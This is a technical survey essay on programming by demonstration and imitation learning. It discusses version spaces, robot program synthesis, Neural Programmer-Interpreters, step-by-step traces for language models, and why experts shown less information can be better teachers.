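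More demonstrations won't recover that rule or reveal that anything is missing, because she makes all of them with the amounts hidden. If she could see the amounts but the software's language couldn't refer to them, her clicks would eventually contradict every available rule and the version space would collapse, as it did for SMARTedit's users. When the mask hides the amounts from her too, her clicks remain consistent with "the overdue invoice", so the misfire produces no warning.

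One way to reduce the risk is to let the user indicate what else might matter. McDaniel describes techniques for programming by demonstration that let users point out normally hidden data as a hint to the software. The clerk could open the amounts on a few lists. The trace would record that she had looked, and the software could restore the rules about amounts as candidates for those lists.

### What a trace rules out

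So far the user has made only one choice at a time. In a longer task, a trace also shows how she got from the start to the result, which helps the software choose between programs. Suppose a language has four operations (add 1, add 3, double and square) and a user turns 3 into 12. Three programs of at most two steps do this:

- add 3, then double
- double, then double again
- square, then add 3

If the trace shows that she passed through 6, we can rule out the program that starts by squaring. If it also shows that she doubled both times, only one program remains. The choice matters for other inputs, since the three programs turn 5 into 16, 20 and 28.

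Any program that reproduces the whole trace also turns the same input into the same output, so the programs that fit the trace are a subset of those that fit the input and output, usually a much smaller one. Maulsby and Witten considered it completely intractable to infer such procedures from inputs and outputs alone. A demonstration breaks the problem into a series of smaller ones.

But a full trace doesn't solve the data description problem. All three rules for the first list of invoices produce the same trace, a click on row 3. To tell them apart, the software needs more varied examples, a mask or some reason to prefer one description.

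Alan Biermann studied how to construct programs from traces in the 1970s, and neural networks such as Neural Programmer-Interpreters later learned from traces too. In *WebRobot*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to repetitive work on websites. Their system records a user doing part of a job and searches for a program that would continue it. They tested it on 76 web tasks and reported that it effectively automated most of them.

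### Learning loops and conditions

*Programming-by-Demonstration for Long-Horizon Robot Tasks* (Patton, Rahmani et al., 2024) shows how software can infer a program with loops from a single demonstration. In the main example, a user teaches a household robot to collect dirty bed sheets. Two rooms have two sheets each, and one of the four is clean. In each room, the user opens a laundry bin, puts the dirty sheets in one by one and closes the bin. The demonstration has 12 actions in total.

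Their system, Prolex, first ignores which particular sheet or bin the user handled, so the trace becomes a string of general actions such as "grab sheet". It then looks for simple regular expressions that match the string. These are patterns in which some parts can repeat and others are optional. Prolex turns a repeating part into a loop and an optional part into an "if" statement. The result is a sketch of the program, with gaps where the objects and conditions should go.

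Prolex fills the gaps by trial and error. A program that collects every sheet would need at least four grabs, but the trace contains only three. Prolex can therefore reject the half-finished program along with every way of completing it.

A condition might test whether a sheet is dirty, but it could also test color or texture if these happen to pick out the same three sheets. Prolex decides which to try first by using BERT, a small language model, to estimate which words best fit the gap. "Dirty" fits better with sheets and laundry bins than a color does. These preferences come from the text BERT was trained on, whereas Eager's came from application developers.

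Patton and colleagues tested Prolex on 40 household tasks in each of three simulated homes, with one demonstration per test. In 80% of the 120 tests, it found a program within two minutes that reproduced the demonstration. Of these programs, 81% were equivalent to the intended one, and the rest were wrong in general even though they fitted the demonstration. Prolex therefore got about 65% of the tests fully right. The demonstrations were unusually clean because Patton and colleagues generated them by running the correct program.

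Most of the wrong programs came from demonstrations that left something out. If a home contained only one object of some type, Prolex might not write a loop for that type. If the user acted on every object of a type, or on none, Prolex had no evidence that the program needed a condition. It generalized better in the more complex homes, which had up to 1,109 objects. As with longer invoice lists, a wrong rule is less likely to pick exactly the right objects by chance when there are more to choose from.

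Patton and colleagues also tried CVC5, a general-purpose solver that could use only the state of the home before and after the task. Even when given the correct sketch, CVC5 solved only 25% of the tasks in the simplest home, while Prolex found a program for 88% of them without that help. This is consistent with traces being more informative, but the two systems also search differently, so the trace may not account for the whole gap.

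Prolex needs a trace of named actions such as "grab". *Abstraction Refinement-Guided Program Synthesis for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboScribe, which starts from the changing positions of the objects and the robot's hand. RoboScribe first trains a neural network to do the entire task in a simulator. If the network fails, RoboScribe compares the failed attempts with the demonstrations and looks for a condition that only the demonstrations meet, such as the hand being close to a block. This condition becomes a subgoal with its own network, and the process repeats until the robot can do the task.

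When the same subgoals recur for several blocks, RoboScribe writes a loop. It then searches for a rule that explains the order in which the demonstrator handled the blocks. For a tower, it learns to place a block only after all the blocks that belong below it are in place.

Cui and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations for each task by steering the robot's hand in a simulator. Far fewer may be enough for a simple task. When the robot had to move one block to a target, it succeeded 99.8% of the time with 10 demonstrations and 99.7% with 50. But it also needed about two million steps of practice in each case, so the demonstrations mainly supplied the structure of the task.

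The learned loops transferred only partly to larger problems. After training on towers of four blocks, RoboScribe succeeded 55% of the time with five blocks and 15% with six. An earlier neural system, ReNN, succeeded less than 5% of the time on the taller towers. RoboScribe's loop can handle any number of blocks in principle, but the networks inside it have to place blocks accurately at heights that were not in their training.

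### Wrong generalizations and the people who check them

Outside a benchmark, there is no correct program to compare with, so the user has to notice when the software has learned the wrong thing. Lau observed that few users of CoScripter, a system that recorded web tasks as plain-text scripts, watched closely enough to notice its mistakes. If CoScripter misinterpreted one step, the rest of the script usually went wrong, but the software still reported that it had finished successfully. These observations come from user studies and informal feedback, and Lau gives no error rates.

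Sheepdog, another of Lau's systems, learned to repair network settings on Windows laptops from traces of experts at work. CoScripter's users could read the script, but Sheepdog stored what it had learned in a statistical model, and the only way to find out what a procedure would do was to run it. System administrators worried that they might send a client a procedure that wiped the hard disk. Lau comments that 99% accuracy will not keep users' trust if the other 1% can be destructive.

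Cypher ran a study in which seven people used Eager without instructions. They performed 17 of 21 tasks correctly by hand, and Eager detected the pattern in all 17. Three people clicked its icon as soon as it appeared, without checking whether the green highlights matched what they wanted. All seven were uncomfortable once Eager took control. Cypher responded by making Eager save a copy of the user's data before taking over and adding a mode that pauses before each action. Cypher also planned a field study to measure how often Eager's programs differed from what people intended.

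More recent systems give users something to inspect before the program runs. *From Operation to Cognition* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) introduced TaskMind, which learns office tasks from one demonstration. Suppose a user searches for "Kilimanjaro", clicks the Wikipedia result, selects the introduction and types a summary. TaskMind uses a language model to infer how each choice depends on earlier ones, for example that she clicked the result most relevant to her search term. It then shows these dependencies as labeled arrows, which she can edit before running the task with another search term.

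Without any edits, TaskMind succeeded on 31 of 39 tasks taken from people's real computer use. It succeeded on 36 after an expert corrected the arrows. A version that used the same language model but didn't spell out the dependencies succeeded on a third of the tasks. Both used a GPT-4 model from 2023, and current models might do better with either method.

Some of TaskMind's generalizations were too specific, such as "find the cell with the year 2019" when the user wanted the year that matched the current item. Others were too abstract, such as "summarize the text" when the user wanted a draft for a presentation. In a user study with 20 participants, 58% of the corrections fixed these two types of error, and another 21% added dependencies that TaskMind had missed.

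The participants also brought their own tasks, and TaskMind automated 15 of the 20, while the version without dependencies automated 4. One person wanted to replace every 1 in a column with "Male" and every 2 with "Female" but demonstrated only the first row. Like Prolex, TaskMind couldn't learn a condition from a demonstration that showed only one of its cases.

The study required participants to review the arrows, and many checked them carefully. They spent an average of 102.5 seconds on edits, compared with 23.5 seconds for the version that took written instructions. This is good evidence that ordinary users can correct a wrong generalization when asked to look for it. People who run a saved task for the fiftieth time may be less careful. A better interface could even make them more trusting, which helps only if the script is right. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *MIWA* that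 their web automation tool halved the time people needed and gave them more confidence in the generated script.

Users can also explain their reasons aloud. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, Kim, Rajca and colleagues (2025) asked 20 experienced soccer players to teach tactics to a computer. Each player wore a mixed-reality headset and acted out a tactic twice among virtual teammates and opponents while describing it. A language model turned the recordings into a program. The players then watched the program run and scored it against a list of criteria they had seen before teaching.

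The first programs scored 70% on average, and they contained 77% of the steps and connections in the flow charts that the players drew of the tactic. Ten players got a program that scored above 80% on at least one of these measures, and nine of the ten had stated the purpose of their actions. For example, one explained that she was passing to a teammate so the teammate could score. Seven of the ten had also described what to do if things went differently. Kim and colleagues didn't assign players to explain more or less, so the better explainers may have been better teachers in other ways.

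Most players then gave one round of corrections. Among those with room for improvement, the match with their flow charts rose by about 17 percentage points on average. The score for the program's behavior rose by about 7 points, which was not statistically significant, and six of the 20 players saw no improvement on either measure.

Some corrections made the program worse. To save time, Kim and colleagues left the original recordings out of one repair step. Two players gave feedback assuming that the system still had their earlier explanations, and the language model deleted parts of the tactic they wanted to keep. When a player finished with "Okay, we can stop here", the model treated this as part of the tactic and cut the program short. In four cases, the program got stuck waiting for a condition that was never met. The players could see that the avatar had stopped, but they couldn't correct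 the program because the system didn't show them which condition had caused this.

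## Training neural networks on recorded steps

A table of cached decisions has no row for an unrecorded context, so the software has to ask a person. A neural network trained on the same decisions always produces an answer. For example, the clerk's table might cover the folders Closed, Correspondence and Drafts, while one tenancy also has a folder called Signed Drafts. The table lookup fails, so the software asks the clerk. With the network, the software might delete the signed papers without warning her, because the folder's name resembles Drafts and the network gives "delete" a probability of 90%.

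In behavioral cloning, a developer adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to maximize

Σᵢ log P_θ(aᵢ | cᵢ),

where cᵢ is a recorded context and aᵢ is the action the overseer took in it. Only recorded contexts appear in the sum, so two networks can score equally well and still treat Signed Drafts in opposite ways. A version space keeps such rival rules side by side, but a trained network contains just one of them. The developer can make the software ask for help whenever the network's highest probability is below, say, 95%. That works only if the probabilities really do drop in unfamiliar cases.

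### Small steps in place of whole replies

Ought's 2017 essay *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace* applies this kind of training to conversations. Dialogue systems of the time learned to predict the next message from the transcript so far. But between messages, a lawyer may weigh several considerations, look up a definition and do a calculation, none of which appears in the transcript. A network would have to infer all of these steps from the messages alone.

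Ought proposed recording the thinking as well. People would keep their notes in a shared outline, and the software would log every small change. A network would learn to predict the next change from the current outline. The network could add, edit, move or delete a note, or choose WAIT, which pauses it until somebody else changes the outline. A note that starts with "@alice" goes as a message to Alice, who never sees most of the other notes, and her reply appears underneath.

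Training on recorded steps gives the network many simple decisions to learn in place of a few hard ones. It also makes it easier for people to help, because they can correct a note in the outline at any time, whereas nobody can usefully edit the vector of numbers in which an ordinary dialogue network stores its state. If the network needs a fact or a calculation, it can post a question for a person or another program to answer.

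The proposal came without experiments. There were plenty of recorded conversations to train on but no recorded outlines, so Ought planned to pay a crowd of contributors to produce them. WAIT is useful only if the network can recognize a task it can't do. Ought noted that dialogue systems were bad at this and mostly set the problem aside.

### The Neural Programmer-Interpreter

In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) of Google DeepMind had already trained a network on steps of about this size, though the steps came from standard algorithms and not from people. Their network, NPI, learned to add numbers the way children do at school. It works on a scratch pad with four rows: the two numbers, the carried digits and the answer. Each row has a pointer, and the network receives only the four values under the pointers.

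At each step t, the network combines three inputs:

hₜ = f(sₜ, pₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here sₜ encodes the four values and any arguments the current program received from its caller, pₜ identifies the current program, and hₜ₋₁ is the network's memory of earlier steps. The network uses hₜ to predict which program to call next, what arguments to pass to it, and whether the current program is finished. If the probability of being finished is above 0.5, control returns to the caller.

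To add 96 and 125, the program ADD first calls ADD1, which handles a single column. ADD1 gets 6 and 5, writes a 1 in the answer row and calls CARRY, which writes a 1 in the carry row, one column to the left. Then LSHIFT moves all four pointers one place to the left. The second column has 9, 2 and the carried 1, so ADD1 writes a 2 and carries again. In the third column it writes another 2, which gives 221.

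The training objective is behavioral cloning with an action in three parts. For every step of every trace, it adds up

log P(next program | hₜ) + log P(arguments | hₜ) + log P(stop or continue | hₜ).

Reed and de Freitas also trained NPI to do bubble sort, which sweeps through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbors that are in the wrong order. They supplied 64 traces for each length from 2 to 20, or 1,216 in total. NPI could then sort lists of up to about 60 numbers. Beyond that, its pointers took the wrong number of steps in a sweep. A conventional network that produced the sorted list directly failed beyond length 25. On lists of 20, NPI sorted almost perfectly after 8 traces, while the conventional network needed more than 250 examples.

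NPI generalized further on addition. Trained on 32 traces for each length from 1 to 20 digits, it was correct on every length Reed and de Freitas tried, up to 3,000 digits. Much of this is explained by NPI seeing only one column at a time. A column contains two digits and possibly a carried 1, so there are only 200 different columns (10 × 10 × 2). The 640 training sums contain about 6,700 columns, so each comes up more than 30 times on average, and a 3,000-digit sum is made up of familiar columns.

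A conventional network did nearly as well when the digits arrived in a similarly convenient order. It received one column at a time from the right, wrote each digit of the answer immediately, and handled sums of just over 2,000 digits, though it trained on twice as many examples. When it had to read both numbers before answering, it barely got past 5 digits, even with far more data. So NPI's design probably mattered less than needing only a few nearby digits for each decision.

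### Recursive traces and a proof

NPI sees only a small part of the list at each step, but a whole sweep of bubble sort happens within one program, and the hidden state h carries information from each step to the next. On a list of 60, the network therefore reaches its last comparison with a much longer history than it ever had in training. Ought wanted to give successive steps to different people to avoid a similar buildup of history.

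Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, fixed this by changing only the traces. In the new traces for addition, ADD handles one column, moves the pointers and then calls itself to add the rest. NPI resets h to zero whenever a program starts, so h carries nothing over from the previous column. They rewrote bubble sort, topological sort and quicksort in the same way. Topological sort orders the points of a network of arrows so that each arrow leads from an earlier point to a later one, and quicksort splits a list in two around one of its values and then sorts both parts.

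| Task | Training traces | Accuracy with ordinary traces | Accuracy with recursive traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200, up to 3 digits | 100% up to 5,000 digits | 100% up to 5,000 digits |
| Bubble sort | 100, up to 2 elements | 6.7% on 3 elements, 0% on 8 | 100% up to 90 elements |
| Topological sort | 6, with 5 or 7 points | 100% up to 120 points | 100% up to 120 points |
| Quicksort | 4, with 5 elements | 73.3% on 11 elements, 0% on 70 | 100% up to 70 elements |

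For addition and topological sort, recursion made a difference only when there was less training data. After training on a single trace from a 5-point graph, the recursive network sorted every test graph correctly, including graphs with 70 points. The ordinary network sorted 6.7% of new 5-point graphs correctly and none with 8 or more points. Cai and colleagues also tried making only one of bubble sort's three loops recursive, but this did not help much. Accuracy was 23% on three elements and zero on eight.

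These tests covered about 30 random problems at each size, which can't rule out rare errors. But recursive traces also allow a proof. Each call now lasts for a limited number of steps, and the network's input at each step comes from a small set. So there are only finitely many sequences of inputs that it can meet within one call. Let V be the set of these sequences, M the network and P the algorithm that it is supposed to copy. It is enough to check that

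M(i) = P(i) for every i in V.

The rest follows by induction, much as in the proof for cached decisions. Suppose the network has matched the algorithm up to some step. Then the scratch pad is as the algorithm would have left it, and the inputs since the current call began form a sequence in V, so the network's next step is also right. The check has to include the base cases, where a program stops (no columns are left), and the reduction rules, which turn a problem into a smaller one (add this column, then call ADD on the rest).

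To find V, Cai and colleagues worked out which inputs can follow one another when the correct algorithm runs. They then looked for problems that together produce every sequence in V. Addition needed 20,181 sums, assuming both numbers have the same length and no leading zeros. Topological sort needed 73 graphs, and quicksort needed only one list of ten numbers. The networks passed every check, although the addition network had trained on only 200 traces.

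Hiding data from the network made the proof easier. In the original bubble sort, the network received the two numbers under its pointers, which made V much larger than necessary. For the proof, Cai and colleagues gave it only the result of comparing them (whether the first was at most as large as the second) and a few facts about the pointers' positions. A single list of ten elements then covered V. Because the new version never received the values, it could also sort anything that has an order.

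The proof assumes that the network gets its inputs as exact symbols. If it had to read handwritten digits, a 7 could look different every time, and no finite set of tests would cover all the possibilities. Cai and colleagues left that case open. Even a low error rate would matter in long problems. A network that misread one digit in a thousand, independently each time, would read all 200 digits of two 100-digit numbers correctly only about 82% of the time. Reed and de Freitas had already tried NPI on images, where it had to move a camera to a standard view of a car. It succeeded in 88.7% of tests on car models that were not in its training data.

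The proof also assumes that the algorithm P is the right one. Even if a similar check showed that a network follows the clerk's rule in every possible folder, the network would still delete the signed agreement in Drafts, because the clerk chose the rule without seeing the files.

NPI never found much practical use. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to NPI's need for complete traces, which are much harder to supply than examples of inputs and correct outputs. The paper's version of NPI needed only a test of whether each program had achieved its intended result.

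### Imitating someone who splits up questions

In the iterated amplification experiments of 2018, one network imitated an expert with a narrow view, and another had access to all the facts. In one task, the facts were a permutation, a rule that rearranges 64 items. A question might ask where item x ends up after 12 applications of the rule. The expert asks where x ends up after 6 applications, receives the answer y, and then asks where y ends up after 6 more. The expert can do this without knowing the permutation. For 13 applications, it also has to look up where the rule sends one item.

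In Christiano and colleagues' notation, H is the expert, H′ is the model that imitates H, and X is the network that answers the questions. X receives the whole permutation, while H sees only the question, the answers to its subquestions and the single facts it looks up. H′ learns from transcripts of H's decisions to predict each subquestion and the final answer. It can also copy symbols from earlier steps, so it can pass y along without any information about where y came from.

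X starts out answering at random, so the contexts H′ handles change as X improves. A fixed set of demonstrations collected at the start would mostly show H reacting to random answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept collecting new decisions from H throughout training. In total, they consulted H 7,000 times for permutations, 6,000 times for evaluating a chain of definitions and 24,000 times for shortest paths, with the other two tasks in between.

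X learned all five tasks. At worst, it learned slightly more slowly than a network trained directly on correct answers, and it used about twice as much computation per question. This is a good result for a method that never uses the correct answers to the full questions. The result depended on the choice of training questions, because X has to answer subquestions as well as the original ones. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose the training questions so that they would also include every likely subquestion.

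Once trained, X answers in one go with all the facts available, whereas the expert sees only some of them. Christiano and colleagues expected that X might solve a problem in a completely different way from H. They considered this an advantage, because splitting a problem into independent pieces can be very inefficient. But a proof like Cai's relies on short calls with few possible inputs, so it would not apply to X.

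### Longer problems for language models

Language models now learn from step-by-step traces written as text, often called chains of thought. The model adds each new step to the end of the text and can normally refer to everything before it. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to write out their steps and still fail on longer problems. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that such models did no better than chance on modular arithmetic with a modulus of 15 or 20 when the inputs were twice as long as in training.

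The format of the steps can greatly affect accuracy. In *The Imitation Game*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used ordinary computer programs to generate traces for 18 tasks and trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on them. Their traces write out every pass through a loop in very small steps, and each step starts with a copy of the values it needs. After training only on short additions, the model correctly solved 97.0% of short ones, 92.5% of medium ones and 86.5% of long ones. With an earlier format, which labels the digits with their positions, the scores were 57.0%, 34.5% and 24.0%.

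Copying the values keeps everything the model needs close by, which gives it something like NPI's narrow view, though it can still refer to the rest. In one task, leaving out the copies cut accuracy on long problems from 62% to 30.8%. In number comparison, it fell only from 90% to 88%, probably because the relevant digits were never far away. For most tasks that still fell short, making one-fifth of the training set medium and long problems quickly raised accuracy on long ones. Hua and colleagues noted that some commercial models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, could already solve these tasks well, so the results are better evidence about this way of training than about the limits of language models.

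Real pointers also work, but not for every kind of network. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) trained networks to add by moving pointers over the digits and reading one at a time. After training on sums of up to 5 digits, Mamba, a newer design with a fixed-size memory, added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. So did an LSTM, the older type of network inside NPI. Transformers trained the same way failed on sums much longer than those in training. This may be because a Transformer can still refer back to everything it has read and written, even though the pointers limit what it reads at each step.

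Mamba's advantage was smaller on other tasks. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, after training with 8 disks, it reached 49% accuracy on 12 disks in the best of ten training runs. Malach and colleagues also trained Mamba and Transformer networks on recordings of a coding agent fixing a bug that ran through up to 16 files. The Transformer did better on small collections of files, with a success rate above 90%, while Mamba did better on collections larger than those in training.

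Another approach is to give each subproblem a fresh context, as in Cai's recursive traces. In the arithmetic experiments by Yang and colleagues, the network with the restricted view kept its lead on traces more than five times the training limit, getting 76.4% of answers right, compared with 9.7% for the network with the full view. Isolating a subproblem removes unfamiliar context around it, but some of the subproblems were themselves longer than any in training, so the network did worse than on shorter traces.

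Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in a harder task, deciding who wins from a position in Go on a 4 × 4 board. They trained small networks on traces of an exact search and counted an answer as correct only if the whole trace was reproduced. With a fresh context for each position, the networks got 91.8% right on searches like those in training and 38.5% on longer ones. With everything in one context, they got 73.4% and 1.0%.

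When they counted only the final answer, win or lose, the network with a single context looked much better, getting 96.9% right on searches of familiar length. But when they checked each step against the rules of the game, only 81.6% of its answers came with a valid argument. In the other cases it had reached the right answer by a shortcut or a lucky mistake, which a tester who looked only at the answers would have missed. The length of a trace can also mislead people. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) studied Transformers trained on the steps of a standard search algorithm and found that the length of their traces may depend largely on what the models recalled from similar training examples, not on how hard the problem was.

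Learning one procedure may not help a model with others. When Hua and colleagues trained their model on one task, it improved little on other tasks that use the same type of algorithm. The skill of handling unread data seems to transfer more easily. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of handling a long prompt through a reference to it. The examples came from unrelated subjects, but the model's performance on four test tasks rose by a median of 28.3%.

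*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes training data that teaches a model to finish one task in a chain and pass the rest to a fresh copy of itself, so that it can carry out the same tasks in new orders. The model must submit each answer to a checker before passing on the remaining tasks, and it gets a second attempt if the first is wrong. In 202 of the 2,479 training dialogues, the model stops after both attempts fail.

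## Copying experts who are shown less than the learner

A network trained on the clerk's log may not get the same data she saw. If she read the files but the network gets only the folder tree, she had more information than the network. If both work from the folder tree, they have the same information. If she worked from the folder tree but the software also saved the text of every file and the network gets that text, she had less information than the network.

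Researchers call the person or program that gives the demonstrations the expert. *RAIL* (2026) gives a condition under which a learner can match an expert exactly. Write e for what the expert sees, l for what the learner sees and a for the expert's action. The condition is

P(a | e, l) = P(a | l),

so that anyone who knows l can predict the action just as well without knowing e. This holds if both see the same things. It also holds if the expert sees only part of what the learner sees, because l then determines e. It usually fails if the expert sees more.

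### Experts who know too much

The 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* gives the example of a person who guides a robot around an obstacle that the robot can't detect. The robot learns to make the same detour when nothing is in the way.

A learner that copies an expert can also miss a step that it needs but the expert doesn't. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes a game with a tiger behind one door and treasure behind the other. Finding the treasure earns 10 points, and finding the tiger loses 100. A player can first listen at the doors, which takes away 1 point and, in the simplest version, reveals where the tiger is. An expert who already knows always opens the right door and never listens. Over many games, this expert opens each door about half the time, so the learner picks a door at random and gets −45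 points on average. If it listened first, it would get 9. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because none of them would include listening.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, use the term imitation gap for this mismatch between the expert's policy and the learner's. They proved that a learner that imitates as well as its view allows ends up with

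π_L(o) = E[π_E(s) | f(s) = o].

When a learner clones an expert, its policy becomes the average of what the expert does in all the situations that look the same to the learner. In one experiment, agents that could see only a few squares around them learned to find a goal on a grid. Cloning worked almost perfectly when the expert could see equally far, but the agents did much worse when the expert could see even slightly further.

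According to *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), a learner with a memory can eventually match a better-informed expert if it can work out the hidden facts from what happens and recover from early mistakes. But it has to train on situations that its own actions lead to. Learners that trained only on recordings of the expert struggled.

A less informed expert may therefore be a better teacher. Meher, He and colleagues (2026), in *Racing the Clock*, trained networks to find as many objects of one kind, such as chairs, as possible in simulated homes within a limited number of steps. One expert program was given the location of every object. Another was not given the contents of rooms it hadn't entered, and relied on general patterns from other homes. With 400 steps, the fully informed expert found 99.8% of the objects and the other found 91.6%, while the networks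 that copied them found 45.0% and 58.0%, respectively. With 2,000 steps, the networks found 65.5% and 72.7%, though their margins of error overlap. The experts also planned differently, one from object to object and the other from room to room, so the information they were given may not explain the whole difference.

### Blindfolded players and robot operators

Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, went further and hid information from human experts that the learner would have. They masked the expert's screen but recorded the full images, so the learner's training data included what the expert could not see.

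Two of the experiments used the video games maze, in which a mouse has to find a piece of cheese, and heist, in which the player collects colored keys to open the locks that guard a gem. Twenty volunteers played 200 levels of each game, once with the whole level visible and once with a mask that showed only the area around their character. In maze, this area was an eighth as wide as the picture. Zisselman and colleagues discarded failed games and trained networks with a memory on the rest. Discarding the failures could itself affect what a network learns.

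On the training levels, networks that copied either kind of player scored close to the maximum. On new levels, the networks that copied masked players kept improving during training, while the others' scores fell slightly. In a version of the maze experiment with 100 training levels and 2,000 recorded games for each network, those that copied masked players scored 6.37 out of 10 on new levels, and those that copied unmasked players scored 3.35.

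Masked players also supplied more data per game, because they took 51.6 steps on average to find the cheese, compared with 28.6 for players who could see the whole maze. To check whether this explained the result, Zisselman and colleagues trained another network on 4,608 unmasked games from the same levels. These games contained 115,290 steps, slightly more than the 103,238 from the masked players, but the network scored only 3.65. A network from earlier research, trained on a million steps by an expert program across 200 levels, scored 4.46.

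In the third experiment, a robot arm had to fit a peg into a hole of the same shape. The operators steered it by watching images from two cameras on its wrist. For the blindfolded demonstrations, software covered the hole in these images, so the operators couldn't see which way to turn the peg. They had to press it against the board and rotate it until it went in. The starting angle varied, so they couldn't memorize the correct rotation. Depending on the shape, the average demonstration took between 61 and 97 steps with the hole visible and between 74 and 194 with it covered.

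Zisselman and colleagues also tried a cruder blindfold, adding random noise to every pixel. For this comparison, they trained the robot on a square peg and a star-shaped one, then tested it on those two and on two new shapes:

| What the operators saw | Successful demonstrations | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
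| Noise up to level 100 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Noise up to level 170 | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Noise up to level 200 | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

The mask raised success on the new shapes from 20% to 100% and from 17% to 96%. It also helped with the familiar shapes, probably because the lighting and the arm's movements never exactly match a demonstration, and a robot that has learned to search can correct for small errors.

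Moderate noise helped almost as much as the mask. With the heaviest noise, the operators failed 42% of the time and the robot learned little. The operators tried a wider range of angles as the noise increased, but more searching did not always make a better demonstration, since the robot did worse at noise level 170 than at level 100.

The robot had 24 attempts at each shape in the main tests. That is too few to tell 96% from 100%, but a rise from 17% to 96% is far too large to be luck. A greater concern is that Zisselman and colleagues operated the robot themselves and knew what result they hoped for. The maze experiment reduces this problem by using volunteers. Some of them may have remembered a level from playing it without the mask, but that would probably have made the mask less effective.

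### The bound

Zisselman and colleagues also proved a limit on how much worse the learner can do than the best possible policy for each task. Leaving out constant factors, the average shortfall in reward is at most

RH × ( ε_expert + ε_train + √(I·A·log(A/δ) / m) + log(N·m/δ) / n )

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. R is the highest total reward available in a task and H is the number of steps, so RH reflects how costly a wrong action could be. The four terms in brackets limit how often the learner takes one.

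The term ε_expert is how often the expert's action differs from the best one, and ε_train is how often the learner fails to reproduce the actions in its own training data. Neither shrinks with more data. The last term covers mistakes within the demonstrated tasks. It shrinks as n, the number of demonstrations per task, increases, and it grows slowly with N, the number of policies the learner could choose from.

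The remaining term covers the step from demonstrated tasks to new ones. A is the number of possible actions, m is the number of demonstrated tasks, and I is the amount of information about the task that reaches the expert, measured as the mutual information between the task and whatever the expert has in mind when choosing an action. This is how much our uncertainty about the task would fall if we knew what the expert had in mind. If there are eight equally likely mazes and the expert knows which one it is, I is 3 bits. If the expert can only narrow it down to four, I is 1 bit.

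Since the term depends on √(I/m), cutting I to a quarter has the same effect as demonstrating four times as many tasks. For a robotics team, a mask may take much less work than quadrupling the number of tasks.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The expert always does the same thing after the same sequence of observations.
- The learner is able to represent the expert's policy, which requires a memory if the expert relies on one.
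- The training error has a known limit.
- The numbers of possible actions and policies are finite.
- The new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones.

The theorem assumes one perfectly consistent expert, whereas the peg experiment had twenty volunteers. It also doesn't cover continuous actions like the robot's movements, so it doesn't apply to the experiment. Zisselman and colleagues expect that known methods could extend the proof to inconsistent experts and infinitely many policies, but continuous actions are harder.

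The bound is also much too loose to predict scores. Suppose a maze has R = 1, H = 500 and four possible actions, with 200 training levels, δ = 0.05 and I of only 1 nat (about 1.4 bits). The term with I is then about 0.3. Multiplying it by RH gives a limit of about 148 on the shortfall, which can't exceed 1 anyway. The experiments didn't measure I either, only signs of searching such as longer routes. A masked player keeps learning about the maze as she walks, so we don't know how much the mask reduced I. The theorem gives a reason to expect that masking the player could help, but the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

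Zisselman and colleagues argue that the blindfold doesn't increase ε_expert if only success counts, because a player who reaches the cheese by a roundabout route still reaches it. This argument doesn't carry over to the clerk. If the choice she would make after reading a draft is the right one, every draft she deletes but would have kept after reading adds to ε_expert.

### Why less information can help

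An ideal decision-maker never does worse with more information, since it can ignore anything that doesn't help. The maze players who saw everything did reach the cheese in about half as many steps. But a learner that copies experts has to work out a general rule from a limited number of examples, and some good behavior is hard to learn that way.

A maze with ten forks in a row, where one of the two branches at each fork is a dead end, has 2^10 = 1,024 possible layouts. A player with a map takes the correct branch every time. If the learner hasn't worked out how to read the map, the player's turns look like an arbitrary list of lefts and rights, and 200 mazes cover less than a fifth of the possible lists. A masked player, who can't see the map, may always try the left branch first and come back if it is a dead end. The learner gets ten examples of this rule from one maze, and the rule works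 in all 1,024 layouts, but it leads to an average of five wrong turns per maze.

The player with the map also follows a general rule, taking the shortest route. But to learn this rule, a network would have to plan a route through the whole picture, and it can fit 200 training mazes more easily by memorizing them.

With enough mazes, the network would have to learn to read the map, and copying the direct routes would then be better. The bound has the same trade-off. Suppose a mask lowers the expert's information from I₁ to I₂ but raises ε_expert by d. If k stands for the factors that don't change, the mask lowers the bound only if

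k(√I₁ − √I₂) / √m > d.

The left side shrinks toward zero as m grows, so a mask that makes the expert's actions worse eventually stops helping. The peg results fit this pattern, since the mask helped most when the robot had trained on the fewest shapes. But the training sets had only two to five shapes, too few to show where the advantage would end.

### What the learner copies

The masked players moved around to find the cheese, and each step showed them more of the maze. The learner copied this searching rather than learning to ignore the hidden content.

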